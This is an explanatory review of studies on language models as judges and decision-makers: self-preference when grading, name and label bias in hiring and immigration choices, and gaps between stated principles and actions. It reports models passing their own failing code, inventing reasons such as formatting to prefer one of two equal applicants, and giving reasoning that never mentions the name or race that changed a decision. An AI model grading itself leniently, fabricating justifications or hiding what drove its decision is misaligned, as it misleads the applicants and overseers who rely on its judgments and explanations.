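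Two of the benchmarks had criteria that a program could check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each of 5,685 tests of the code served as a criterion. The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

self-preference = share of own failures passed / share of unrelated models' failures passed

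A value of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient toward itself and others. Dividing by its leniency toward others keeps general leniency from being mistaken for self-preference.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges scored above 1, but only two of those results were statistically reliable. The evidence from code was much stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its own failing code 1.8 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. The ratio was 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5. Like the anchoring measure, this ratio can be large when both shares are small, and GPT-5's verdicts on the code were 97% accurate overall.

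GPT-5 also writes better code than most of the other models, so its mistakes are probably harder for any judge to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often the 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio fell but was still about 14 in the two hardest groups. GPT-OSS-120B's fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which shows no clear self-preference, though its ratio was higher on easier answers.

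Using several judges helped in some cases. The researchers had the largest model from each of five families (GPT-5 for the GPT family) vote on every criterion. These are the ratios for each model's code.

| Model that wrote the code | Judged by itself | Judged by the committee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
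| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

On IFEval, the committee made no statistically reliable difference for any of the five judges. Even on code, it passed GPT-5's failures four times as often as those of unrelated models, although four of its five members had no reason to favor GPT-5. Some of the apparent self-preference is therefore probably due to GPT-5's mistakes being hard to find. The judges also tended to make the same errors, and voting can't correct an error that most of them make.

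A model can favor its own output because it repeats its own mistakes. If it misread a programming problem when it wrote the code, it will probably misread the problem again when it checks the code. More precise criteria would not help, because the model can interpret a criterion correctly and still be wrong about whether its code meets it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before judging on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from about 1.0 to 1.6.

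Rubrics did help in one way, since judges on IFEval showed much less self-preference when they checked each answer against the criteria than when they compared two answers directly. However, checking one criterion at a time, the usual remedy for the halo effect, led to slightly more self-preference than checking them all at once.

Pombal and colleagues then tested the judges on HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria often require judgment. No program can check these criteria, so they compared each judge with the majority vote of five large models. After adjusting for how generous each judge was overall, they found that Gemma 3 4B gave its own answers almost 11 points too many on a 100-point scale, the largest self-preference they found. Gemma 3 4B was also the smallest Gemma model and agreed with the majority less often than any other judge. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points, Claude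 Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none.

The true figures may be somewhat higher, because every family had a model on the panel that set the standard. Even 4.6 points could change which of two leading models ranks first.

In this study, judges favored themselves more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. They also favored themselves more on criteria that deduct points for a fault, where self-preference means overlooking the fault. They showed comparatively little self-preference when judging whether an answer followed an instruction, which is easier to verify. This fits the idea that vague criteria leave more room for bias, but the researchers did not test this directly by comparing vague and precise versions of the same criterion.

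An alternative to better criteria is to hide who wrote each text, which removes the effect of names. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge blog posts under true and false names. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whoever had written the post, and false names changed votes by up to 50 percentage points. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that a filename could also change a text's score, and suggests scrambling such information before the judge sees it.

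Whether hiding names also removes self-preference depends on what the judge reads. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognize. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), the judges ranked written answers to medical questions, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Self-preference also persisted in seven of the eight judges when the prompt had no rubric, and it was no weaker than with a rubric.

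The most likely reason for the difference is that written answers reflect their authors' habits. Pombal and colleagues asked nine of their judges to guess which answers they had written. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.9 for answers the judges recognized and 0.7 for those they did not.

Deleting the career consultancy's name from A's file is worthwhile but may not be enough. If A wrote the application with the same model that the police department uses as a judge, the model may still give its own phrasing higher marks for "clear communication". The department could also have a model from another family score the files, and closely read any file where the scores disagree.

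## Explicit criteria in AI decisions about people

Deleting the consultancy's name from A's file removes one irrelevant cue, but names, pronouns, colleges and hobbies can still reveal an applicant's gender or ethnic origin. The police department can instruct its model to ignore all of these and judge applicants only on experience and education. To find out whether the instruction works, the department has to measure which details affect the model's judgments.

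### Estimating a model's weights

A factorial experiment does this by varying each attribute independently. With two attributes, the department would write four versions of one application, combining long or short street experience with a degree or no degree. Suppose the model gives them these scores.

| | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Long experience | 9 | 8 |
| Short experience | 6 | 5 |

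The average score is 8.5 with long experience and 5.5 with short, so long experience adds 3 points. A degree adds 1 point, because the average is 7.5 with one and 6.5 without. Adding a man's or a woman's name makes eight versions, which researchers can use to measure the effect of the name. They can also test whether the effect of experience depends on the name, for example by adding 3 points for a man but only 2 for a woman. Statisticians call this an interaction.

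Unlike in Feuer and colleagues' regressions, the researchers set the attributes themselves, so the attribute must have caused any consistent difference in scores.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* used this design for software developers on a European freelance platform. The researchers combined 10,800 invented profiles with 16 project descriptions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate how likely the client was to hire the freelancer in each pair, on a 10-point scale. The projects required five years of experience and paid €400 a day. The baseline in the table is a well-matched European man with a master's degree, and each row shows how much the score changed when one of his attributes changed.

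| Change to the profile | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the offer | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work, but the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 |
| Arabic-sounding man's name | +0.001 |

Both effects of names were too small to distinguish from zero. A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in scores, so the model behaved much as if it were applying a rubric.

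Most of these weights are sensible, but the penalty for a low rate is odd, since a client would normally prefer to pay less. In its explanations, the model treated a low rate as a possible sign of inexperience, even though the profile stated how many years the freelancer had worked. Nobody had given the model that criterion, which could hurt people who charge less because they urgently need work.

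The near-zero averages for names also hid some differences. When everything matched the project, a man with an Arabic-sounding name scored 0.026 points lower than one with a European name. But too little experience lowered his score by 0.071 points less, so among underqualified candidates he scored 0.045 higher. Having no track record lowered his score by 0.068 points more. The paper concludes that the model applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups. That seems too strong, since the differences are less than a tenth of a point and would matter only in close calls. However, gender, ethnicity and education counted for more in a preliminary test where the model ranked profiles side by side.

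Researchers can estimate weights from choices as well as scores. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as US immigration officers and choose between two invented applicants 10,000 times. Their statistical model gives each applicant a total T, which is again a weighted sum, and assumes that

probability of choosing applicant 1 = exp(T₁) / (exp(T₁) + exp(T₂))

If the applicants differ only in gender, their totals differ only by the weight on being male. That weight was −0.34 for GPT-3.5, which means it would choose the woman about 58% of the time. For GPT-4 it was −0.52, or about 63%. For Americans who had made the same kind of choice in an earlier experiment, it was −0.13, or about 53%.

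When Mao and Zhao interviewed GPT-3.5 about its standards, it answered that gender should not influence immigration decisions. The interviews could also suggest a bias that the choices lacked. GPT-4 answered that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need additional scrutiny, but its choices slightly favored Iraqi and Sudanese applicants over otherwise identical Indian ones. Both models are now very old, but comparing choices between otherwise identical applicants works on any model, and it is a better way to learn how much weight a model gives each attribute than asking the model.

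### Whether the better-qualified applicant wins

Estimated weights show which factors a model counts, but an employer also wants to know whether it picks the right person. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested this with pairs of résumés in which one was better by design. They had two language models write résumés that met every requirement of a real job advertisement, then improve them by adding one to three preferred qualifications or weaken them by removing one to three required ones. The better résumé in each pair had every qualification the other had and at least one more, so by the Pareto rule the screening model should choose it.

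Nine models compared pairs of résumés and could choose an applicant or decline to. When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% or 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. The figures were 83% and 90% for GPT-5, and 50% and 59% for GPT-4o-mini. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, Claude and GPT-5 chose correctly in at least 98% of pairs.

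The typical model failed to choose anyone in 93% of its errors and chose the worse applicant in only 7%. Some of the failures to choose may not be real errors, since a recruiter could reasonably treat one extra "preferred" skill as too minor to decide a case.

Castleman and colleagues also reworded a résumé without changing the qualifications and gave the two versions different names or affiliations. The right response was to decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 99% of the time and GPT-5 98%, but Gemma 3 12B only 37%. Some models acknowledged that the applicants were equally qualified and then made up a reason to prefer one, such as better formatting, even though the formatting was similar.

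When résumés mentioned race or gender explicitly, for example through an award from a professional association, models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of pairs of equally qualified candidates and the other groups in 24% on average. White men also did worst when the models had to pick a candidate, although GPT-5's choices were nearly balanced. For a German-speaking sales job, the gaps were smaller or reversed.

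### Telling a model to count only relevant evidence

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four instructions meant to reduce bias by telling models what to ignore. They gave models real résumés of IT workers, changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the applicant. The longest instruction told the model to "anchor evaluations in objective, job-relevant evidence" and warned against favoring or disfavoring any group.

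With a bare prompt, the instructions seemed to work, since group differences were mostly close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, the job locations and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The table shows the leads in interview rates, in percentage points, for the longest instruction.

| Model | Black applicants' lead, bare prompt | Black applicants' lead, company details | Women's lead, company details |
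|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −0.9 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.1 | 13.0 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

An explicit instruction to use only job-relevant criteria therefore did not remove group differences, and neither did the other three instructions. But Karvonen and Marks report no results for the detailed prompt without an instruction, so we can't tell whether or how the instructions changed the gaps.

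Meta's text had much the same effect without its passages praising diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favor Black applicants and women. A description of Palantir's culture for a job in Texas also had a similar effect.

One explanation is that names matter most in close calls, and that the company details created more close calls by making the models choosier. This fits much of Karvonen and Marks's data and is simpler than their own view, that the parts of a prompt interact unpredictably. With those details, Claude interviewed about 64% of applicants, down from about 84%. The two models with the smallest gaps still interviewed around 80% or more.

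Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer again made Gemini and GPT-4o less selective. Averaged over the four instructions, Gemini's racial gap fell from 8.4 points to 0.1, and GPT-4o's fell from 6.6 to 3.9. When the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps rose to 7.4 and 4.6 points.

*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that it matters how closely matched the candidates are. The best candidate met three criteria (education, experience and skills), while each rival met two. Adding a CEO's recommendation to a rival's résumé lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.5 points in one test. When the rivals met only one criterion, the recommendation had practically no effect.

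Unlike Karvonen and Marks, they also found that a warning helped. In another run, the recommendation lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.5 points without a warning to guard against bias and by 2 points with one. A false claim of a prestigious background lowered it by 10 points without the warning and by 1 point with it. Warnings may work better on recommendations than on names because a recommendation is a separate sentence that a model can identify and discount. The cues in this test were also partly relevant, since a recruiter who believed that a candidate had a degree from MIT would not be biased in counting it under education.

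Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's activations. For each layer, they averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and used the difference to define a direction u. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

They did the same for gender. Unlike an instruction to disregard race, this edit makes race harder for the model to detect. It reduced the average gaps in four open-weight models to less than 2.5 points. It also helped when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. That test compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory.

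The edit can have side effects. Gemma 3 12B's score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points, and it selected 67% of applicants for interviews instead of 54%. The edit also requires access to the model's internals, which most employers using a commercial model don't have.

### Influences that the reasoning never mentions

The police department could read the model's reasoning for signs of bias but would probably find none. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations in cases where models had treated groups differently and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed, and found no acknowledgment of the change in its reasoning.

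One of these résumés described about 20 years of IT work, mostly for the military. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, Claude wrote that her skills would transfer to a private company, and accepted her. When the applicant was named Todd Baker, Claude counted his military background and lack of experience in modern technology companies against him, and rejected him. As with the students who evaluated police chiefs, the importance of a criterion depended on who the applicant was.

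Finding such cases usually requires someone to guess which cue to change. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the guessing. A language model reads a few applications and proposes attributes that might matter. For each attribute, it writes two versions of many applications, one with more of the attribute and one with less. The size of the effect is

Δ = acceptance rate with more of the attribute − acceptance rate with less

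Under this method, an attribute counts as a hidden influence if Δ is statistically significant and the attribute is cited in the reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The researchers tested seven models on job, loan and university applications.

| Decision | Lead for women | Lead for racial or ethnic minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Job interview | 2.8–5.1 points, in five models | 2.7–5.1 points, in five models |
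| Loan | 1.5–2.8 points, in five models | 2.0–6.0 points, in two models |
| University place | 2.6–6.0 points, in three models | 2.6–5.8 points, in four models |

Every hidden effect of gender favored women, and every hidden effect of race or ethnicity favored the minority group. The method also found influences that few people would have thought to test. QwQ-32B favored Spanish-speaking applicants by 4 points for a job that did not require Spanish. Two Gemma models had loan approval rates 3.3 and 4.4 points higher when the application had a formal tone.

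The consistent direction of the effects is more convincing than any single estimate, because a third of them had confidence intervals that included zero. An unmentioned influence isn't necessarily unfair, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgment to whoever uses the method. The method reports only unmentioned influences, though a model can also mention an influence that is harmful. Grok 4.1 Fast often speculated about applicants' race, sometimes adding that it was irrelevant, so the method would not report race as a hidden influence even if it had changed the decision.

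These hiring experiments relied heavily on technology jobs and American ideas of race, so they don't show that language models generally favor women and minorities. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés from Singapore with the names removed. The résumés differed only in details such as languages, volunteering and hobbies, and the models favored those with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking for an explanation sometimes seemed to make the bias worse. A department therefore can't assume which groups its model favors, or correct the bias by giving every woman a few extra points.

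### Stated standards and the ones that fit the scores

People also state some standards more readily than others. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for unstated standards in peer review. They first asked OpenAI's o3-mini, without showing it any papers, what makes one scientific paper appear stronger than another. They then gave it summaries of pairs of papers in which human reviewers had scored one much higher, and asked it to explain the difference. Because people gave the scores, the study shows how a model explains human verdicts, which may differ from how it would reach its own.

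In each round, the model proposed five explanations and checked which pairs they fitted. It then had to find different explanations for the remaining pairs. After four rounds, its 20 explanations covered 97% of the pairs. The table compares the five standards that gained the most prominence once the model saw real papers and the five that lost the most.

| Standards | Share of the model's answers before seeing papers | Share of its explanations of real scores | Share of mentions in reviewers' comments |
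|---|---|---|---|
| Gained most, such as storytelling and links between fields | 15% | 61% | 21% |
| Lost most, such as rigor | 68% | 17% | 50% |

Bao and colleagues conclude that reviewers favor papers that tell a good story but write about rigor. This is plausible, and the qualities reviewers praised or criticized in their comments explained only 6% of the variation in their scores. But the method may exaggerate the contrast. The model had to propose new kinds of explanation after the obvious ones, so it proposed storytelling for pairs that rigor had failed to explain. Papers that reviewers liked may also seem better told, for the same reason that a good essay scores well on every trait. And mistakes in a proof are hard to find in a summary, although the model's judgments of summaries agreed with its judgments of full papers 89% of the time.

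None of these studies had a model choose hiring criteria both before and after it learned an applicant's gender or race, as Uhlmann and Cohen did with people. The department could easily test this by asking a model to weight the criteria in one conversation that contains only the job description, and in others that also contain the applicant's file, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. In further conversations, it could show the model both the file and the weights from the first conversation, to test whether the model keeps to those weights once it knows who the applicant is.

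### When following the criteria increases the disparity

Even a model that passed this test could treat people unfairly, because the criteria themselves may be bad. Suppose, in an invented example, that two groups of applicants are equally able to do a job, but the rubric requires unbroken employment. In the first group, 90% meet the rule. In the second, which includes more people who have taken time off to care for children or parents, 70% do. If the judge applies the rule strictly and accepts everyone else, the ratio of the groups' selection rates is

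0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78

Now suppose a careless judge ignores the rule half the time, at random. Half of the applicants with a gap then get through, so the selection rates rise to 95% and 85%:

0.85 / 0.95 ≈ 0.89

The careless judge treats the groups more equally. Out of 100 able applicants from each group, the strict judge rejects 10 from one group and 30 from the other, while the careless judge rejects about 5 and 15. Making the careless judge follow this rubric strictly would double the number of able applicants it rejects and widen the gap between the groups.

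Castleman and colleagues' test would not catch this, because it takes the requirements in the job advertisement as given. A model that always preferred the applicant with unbroken employment would get a perfect score.

The careless judge can give two applicants with identical employment gaps different answers for no reason, and the second group still does worse. If the rule is also unwritten, the department may notice the disparity without finding its cause. To find it, the department would have to think of employment gaps and vary them in a factorial experiment, or hope that an automated search proposed them.

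With a written rule, the department can count how many people in each group the rule excludes. It can also check whether past employees with gaps did the job any worse. If they did not, the department can delete the line from the rubric, which brings the ratio to 1 if the judge follows the rubric. A judge that follows the rubric faithfully makes a bad criterion more harmful while it remains, but also makes removing it effective.

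In one of their instructions, Karvonen and Marks left this check to the model, telling it to verify that any requirement an applicant lacked was truly necessary and not an arbitrary filter. With the company details in the prompt, Black applicants still led by 5 to 10 points in the three commercial models. The experiment did not measure whether the models recognized bad requirements, but a model allowed to waive requirements case by case could excuse a career gap in an applicant it already favors and hold a similar gap against another.

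## Whether models act on the principles they state

A department that lets its model waive requirements will want to know beforehand how the model would use that freedom. The department can ask the model what principles it follows, but the answer is useful only if the model acts on those principles.

Say-do consistency is the agreement between the principles a model states and the choices it makes. To measure it, researchers ask the model to state a principle in general terms, present concrete cases where it applies, usually in separate conversations, and count how often the choices match the principle. Several studies borrow the economics terms *stated preferences*, for what someone reports wanting, and *revealed preferences*, for what their choices imply they want.

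A model's choice can conflict with its stated principle for several reasons. Suppose the police department's model says that experience matters more than education, but then picks B, who has more education and less experience. The model may have changed its principle once it saw the applicants. It may have kept the principle but misapplied it, for instance by misreading B's file. Or honesty may reasonably have outweighed experience, because A's last employer fired A for falsifying reports. In that case the model was right to pick B, and its general answer just left out honesty.

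The department could tell these explanations apart with a few more questions. If the model now ranks education first, its principle has changed. If it rates B as more experienced, it has misapplied the principle. If it picks A once the department deletes the firing from the file, its decision depended on honesty. Most studies only count mismatches, so their results depend heavily on how good their questions are.

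### Matched questions about words and deeds

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, tried to exclude competing principles. They wrote 1,225 pairs of two-option questions. A "word" question asks about a general belief, such as whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate. The matching "deed" question asks the model, as a summer camp counselor, to choose between a competitive obstacle course and a team-building challenge. GPT-4 wrote the deed questions, and two graduate students checked them and rewrote about 15%.

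The consistency score is the share of pairs in which the model picks matching options, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 76%, Llama 3 70B Instruct 73% and Llama 2 7B Chat 49%. To interpret the 76%, suppose a model follows its stated principle in a share p of the pairs and picks at random in the rest. Its score would be

p + (1 − p) / 2

which is 0.76 when p is 0.52. On this simple assumption, GPT-4 Turbo's stated principle settled its choice only about half the time.

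Not every match or mismatch shows whether a model acts on its principles, though. GPT-4 Turbo was most consistent on ethical values (84%), where the questions have right answers. A model can match there by giving the right answer both times, even if its first answer has no influence on its second. On personal values with no right answer, such as whether to make one's parents proud, it scored 67%. The benchmark also has 101 pairs from an economics textbook. A model may correctly state that GDP counts only final goods, but then misapply the principle by adding the price of a car's tires to the price of the car.

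Some models seem to have had no firm principle to act on. Before it was fine-tuned to follow instructions, Mistral 7B gave the options nearly the same probabilities in the word questions as in the deed questions, yet its answers matched in only 63% of pairs. When two options are almost equally likely, a small difference in wording can change which one the model picks. Xu and colleagues conclude that such models lack strong beliefs.

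All of these models are now old, but the researchers ruled out some simpler explanations for the inconsistency. It persisted when they wrote new situations for 50 of the pairs, and models usually gave the same answer to a reworded question.

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested models on 56 values, such as loyalty, creativity and social power, each in 132 contexts that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. A model first rated how much it agreed with the value in that context, then chose between two actions, one expressing the value and the other rejecting it.

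Their main results look alarming, with alignment rates from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. But these are F1 scores, which here work out as

F1 = 2 × (value rejected both times) / (2 × (value rejected both times) + mismatches)

Under this formula, a model's score doesn't improve when it endorses a value and acts on it, even though models endorse most values. By a simple count, the seven models' stated values and actions mismatched in only 14% to 19% of 7,392 cases. If a model endorsed three quarters of the values in each task, and its answers in the two tasks were unrelated, they would mismatch in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of cases.

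Some of the remaining mismatches are doubtful too. In the context of religion in the United States, one model agreed with loyalty but chose to criticize members of its religious group publicly when it disagreed with them. The action was worded as an alternative to "unwavering support" in every instance, which is more than most people mean by loyalty. In the context of work in India, a model disagreed with social power but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, which are ordinary parts of management. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a forced choice between two actions may oversimplify.

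### When the details should change the answer

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and counted how often the models favored each of two competing principles. The researchers then tested the same principles in concrete cases. Their simplest measure of deviation is the absolute difference between the share of general answers that favor a principle and the share of concrete choices that do. It averaged 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model would show a 37-point difference if, for example, it favored a principle in 90% of its general answers but only 53% of its concrete choices.

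They also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

This second measure averaged 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini, which Gu and colleagues interpret as a deeper change in GPT's internal reasoning. Their interpretation goes too far, because both measures use the same counts of answers. The second is more sensitive when the general answers were nearly unanimous. A fall of 40 percentage points gives 0.51 if it starts at 90%, but 0.33 if it starts at 60%.

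The bigger problem is what counts as a deviation. GPT-4.1 answered that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to have a self-driving car swerve and hit one person instead of five, but not to have it hit two people instead of five. The researchers counted the second choice as a deviation. A strict utilitarian would swerve both times, but GPT-4.1 had not stated that principle. It had answered only whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable.

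Comparing a model's answers in two concrete cases can be more informative than the principle it states. GPT-4.1 chose a partner for Peter and then for Kate, who had the same income and was equally attractive. It picked the more attractive person for Peter and the higher earner for Kate. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender. In another pair of questions, someone who had contributed less than others demanded an equal bonus. The model attributed the demand to self-interest when a colleague made it, but answered that performance is hard to measure when the prompt put the model itself in that position. The model applied a double standard in both pairs, whatever principle it had stated beforehand.

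In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models reason consistently within one ethical tradition. They worded each of four scenarios in nine ways, three in the spirit of deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), three in the spirit of utilitarianism (by outcomes) and three in the spirit of virtue ethics (by character). Three small open-weight models answered all 36 prompts. With help from Gemini, the researchers translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between answers to the same scenario in the same tradition.

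The paper reports contradiction rates of up to 78%, but that figure comes from 7 of 9 pairs of answers to a single scenario. Overall, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted under deontology (25%), 7 under utilitarianism (19%) and 3 under virtue ethics (8%). The paper gives averages of 22% for utilitarianism and about 14% for virtue ethics, which don't match its own tables.

Even the lower figures don't measure whether models act on stated principles, because the models neither stated a principle nor were given one to follow. The three wordings also contain different arguments. In the scenario with the 78% rate, someone tells their dying mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the grocery store. One prompt includes an argument that this lie violates a universal duty, followed by a question about whether it is morally correct. Another includes an argument that telling the truth would put a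 rigid rule above the duty to protect her, followed by a question about whether that is correct. Llama hedged both times, writing first that the answer depends on motives and consequences, and then that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Few people would call these answers contradictory, but Nokhiz and colleagues count them as a conflict.

### Allowing a model to answer "it depends"

These examples support the broader objection that many say-do gaps come from how the questions are asked. A general question leaves out details that should change the verdict, much as a rubric with conflicting criteria may leave a case undecided. Forcing a choice makes this worse. If a model has no general view on whether honesty matters more than kindness but must pick one, its answer will mean little, and its later choices will often contradict it.

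Gu and colleagues had to exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions, even when told to choose. They suspect its training taught it to avoid criticism by not committing itself. That may be so, but "it depends" is also the right answer to many of these questions.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much the answer format affects the rank correlation between stated and revealed preferences in 24 models. When models could stay neutral or abstain on the general questions, the preferences they did state correlated substantially better with their forced choices in concrete cases. But when they could also abstain in the concrete cases, they abstained so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

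Forcing models to give general answers does seem to create false inconsistencies, but letting them always abstain produces too little data to measure consistency. It is better to make stating a principle optional and then require a choice in the specific case. This also matches the police department's situation, since it eventually has to hire someone.

People's stated values don't predict their choices much better than models' do. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, including security, achievement and benevolence, then had them choose among actions in dilemmas based on Reddit posts. Questionnaire answers correlated with choices at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Some of the mismatch in people must be noise, since they gave the same answer only 69% of the time when they saw a dilemma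 again with its options reordered.

Models' stated principles were less reliable than their choices. Rewording the prompts changed their questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average, compared with 2.5% for their choices in the dilemmas. Xu and colleagues also found that models' actions were more stable than their statements. A gap between the two may therefore mean that a model behaves consistently but describes itself inaccurately.

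Several designs meet at least part of the objection. The matched pairs of words and deeds exclude conflicts between principles. Making statements optional removes the answers that a model gives only because it has to. Comparisons like the one between Peter and Kate change a single detail that should not matter. In *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, Shi, Li and colleagues ask a model how it would behave if a particular input changed. The department could ask whether the model would still pick A without the degree, then delete the degree and check whether it does. A mismatch is hard to blame on missing details when the question is that specific.

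### Whether thinking about values first closes the gap

If a model departs from its principles in real cases because it doesn't consider them, having it reason about them first might help. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen tested this in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), using 4,941 requests for advice. They partly addressed the objection by asking about each case separately. The model stated whether advice to that person should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the same ten basic values. In separate tasks, it then wrote the advice either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning.

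An LLM judge identified which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. The table shows how well these matched the stated values in 500 of the cases, as an F1 score averaged over the three possible answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
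| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning lowered the match in three of the four models and raised it slightly in Gemini. GPT-4o's reasoning often included values such as power, achievement and stimulation that its advice did not reflect. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, reasoning that looks principled but does not lead to matching action.

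The label is harsher than the evidence supports. With reasoning, GPT-4o's average distance between stated and expressed values on the full set rose from 0.169 to 0.179, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the ten values, the advice was off by a total of about 3.4 steps without reasoning and 3.6 with it, where one step is the difference between encouraging a value and staying neutral. The scoring also treats any value the advice doesn't mention as neutral, so a model that considers ambition and sensibly decides not to bring it up looks inconsistent, even though rejecting some considerations is part of deliberating.

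The experiment also differs from criteria-first prompting in that its reasoning prompt defined the ten values but let the models decide which to express. The result suggests that reasoning afresh doesn't make a model return to values it stated elsewhere, but it doesn't show what happens when a model reasons from a fixed list of its own commitments.

Xu and colleagues found only a small benefit from asking models to explain their guiding belief before answering a deed question. GPT-4 Turbo's consistency rose from 76% to 79%, but consistency fell from 54% to 48% for ChatGLM3, a much smaller model. The models could produce a reasonable belief to justify their choice, but it was not necessarily the belief they had stated earlier.

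Checking the finished advice worked better than repairing the reasoning. Rakshit and colleagues had other models compare GPT-4o's immediate advice with its stated values and rewrite the advice where they differed. The score for how well the advice matched the values rose from 0.45 to 0.54 with one rewrite allowed, and to 0.58 with two. Repairing the reasoning left the score at 0.43 or 0.44, about where it had been. Because the same kind of LLM judge guided the rewriting and scored the results, these gains may be overstated. But people who compared the versions blind also thought the rewritten advice matched the stated values better in 65% to 68% of comparisons that were not ties.

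### When every model makes the same promise

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks in a continuing role, under workplace pressure. They gave three recent open-weight models the role of a compliance-aware assistant with memories of having resisted pressure to cut corners. They first asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. In the same conversation, they then gave it a multiple-choice case from one of 12 regulated fields and challenged its decision. Some cases also included a deadline, a manager who wanted the rule broken, or an argument that the rule was not legitimate.

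A separate model rated the agents' professed commitment on a scale of 1 to 5 and gave a 4 or 5 in all 5,760 runs. The table shows the main condition, with 480 runs per model.

| Model | Average professed commitment | Followed the rule after the challenge | Broke it despite strong commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.98 | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.94 | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.90 | 93.8% | 6.2% |

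A question that always gets the same answer can't help predict behavior. By Bayes' rule, for GLM,

P(breaks rule | professes commitment) = P(professes commitment | breaks rule) × P(breaks rule) / P(professes commitment) = 1 × 0.062 / 1 = 0.062

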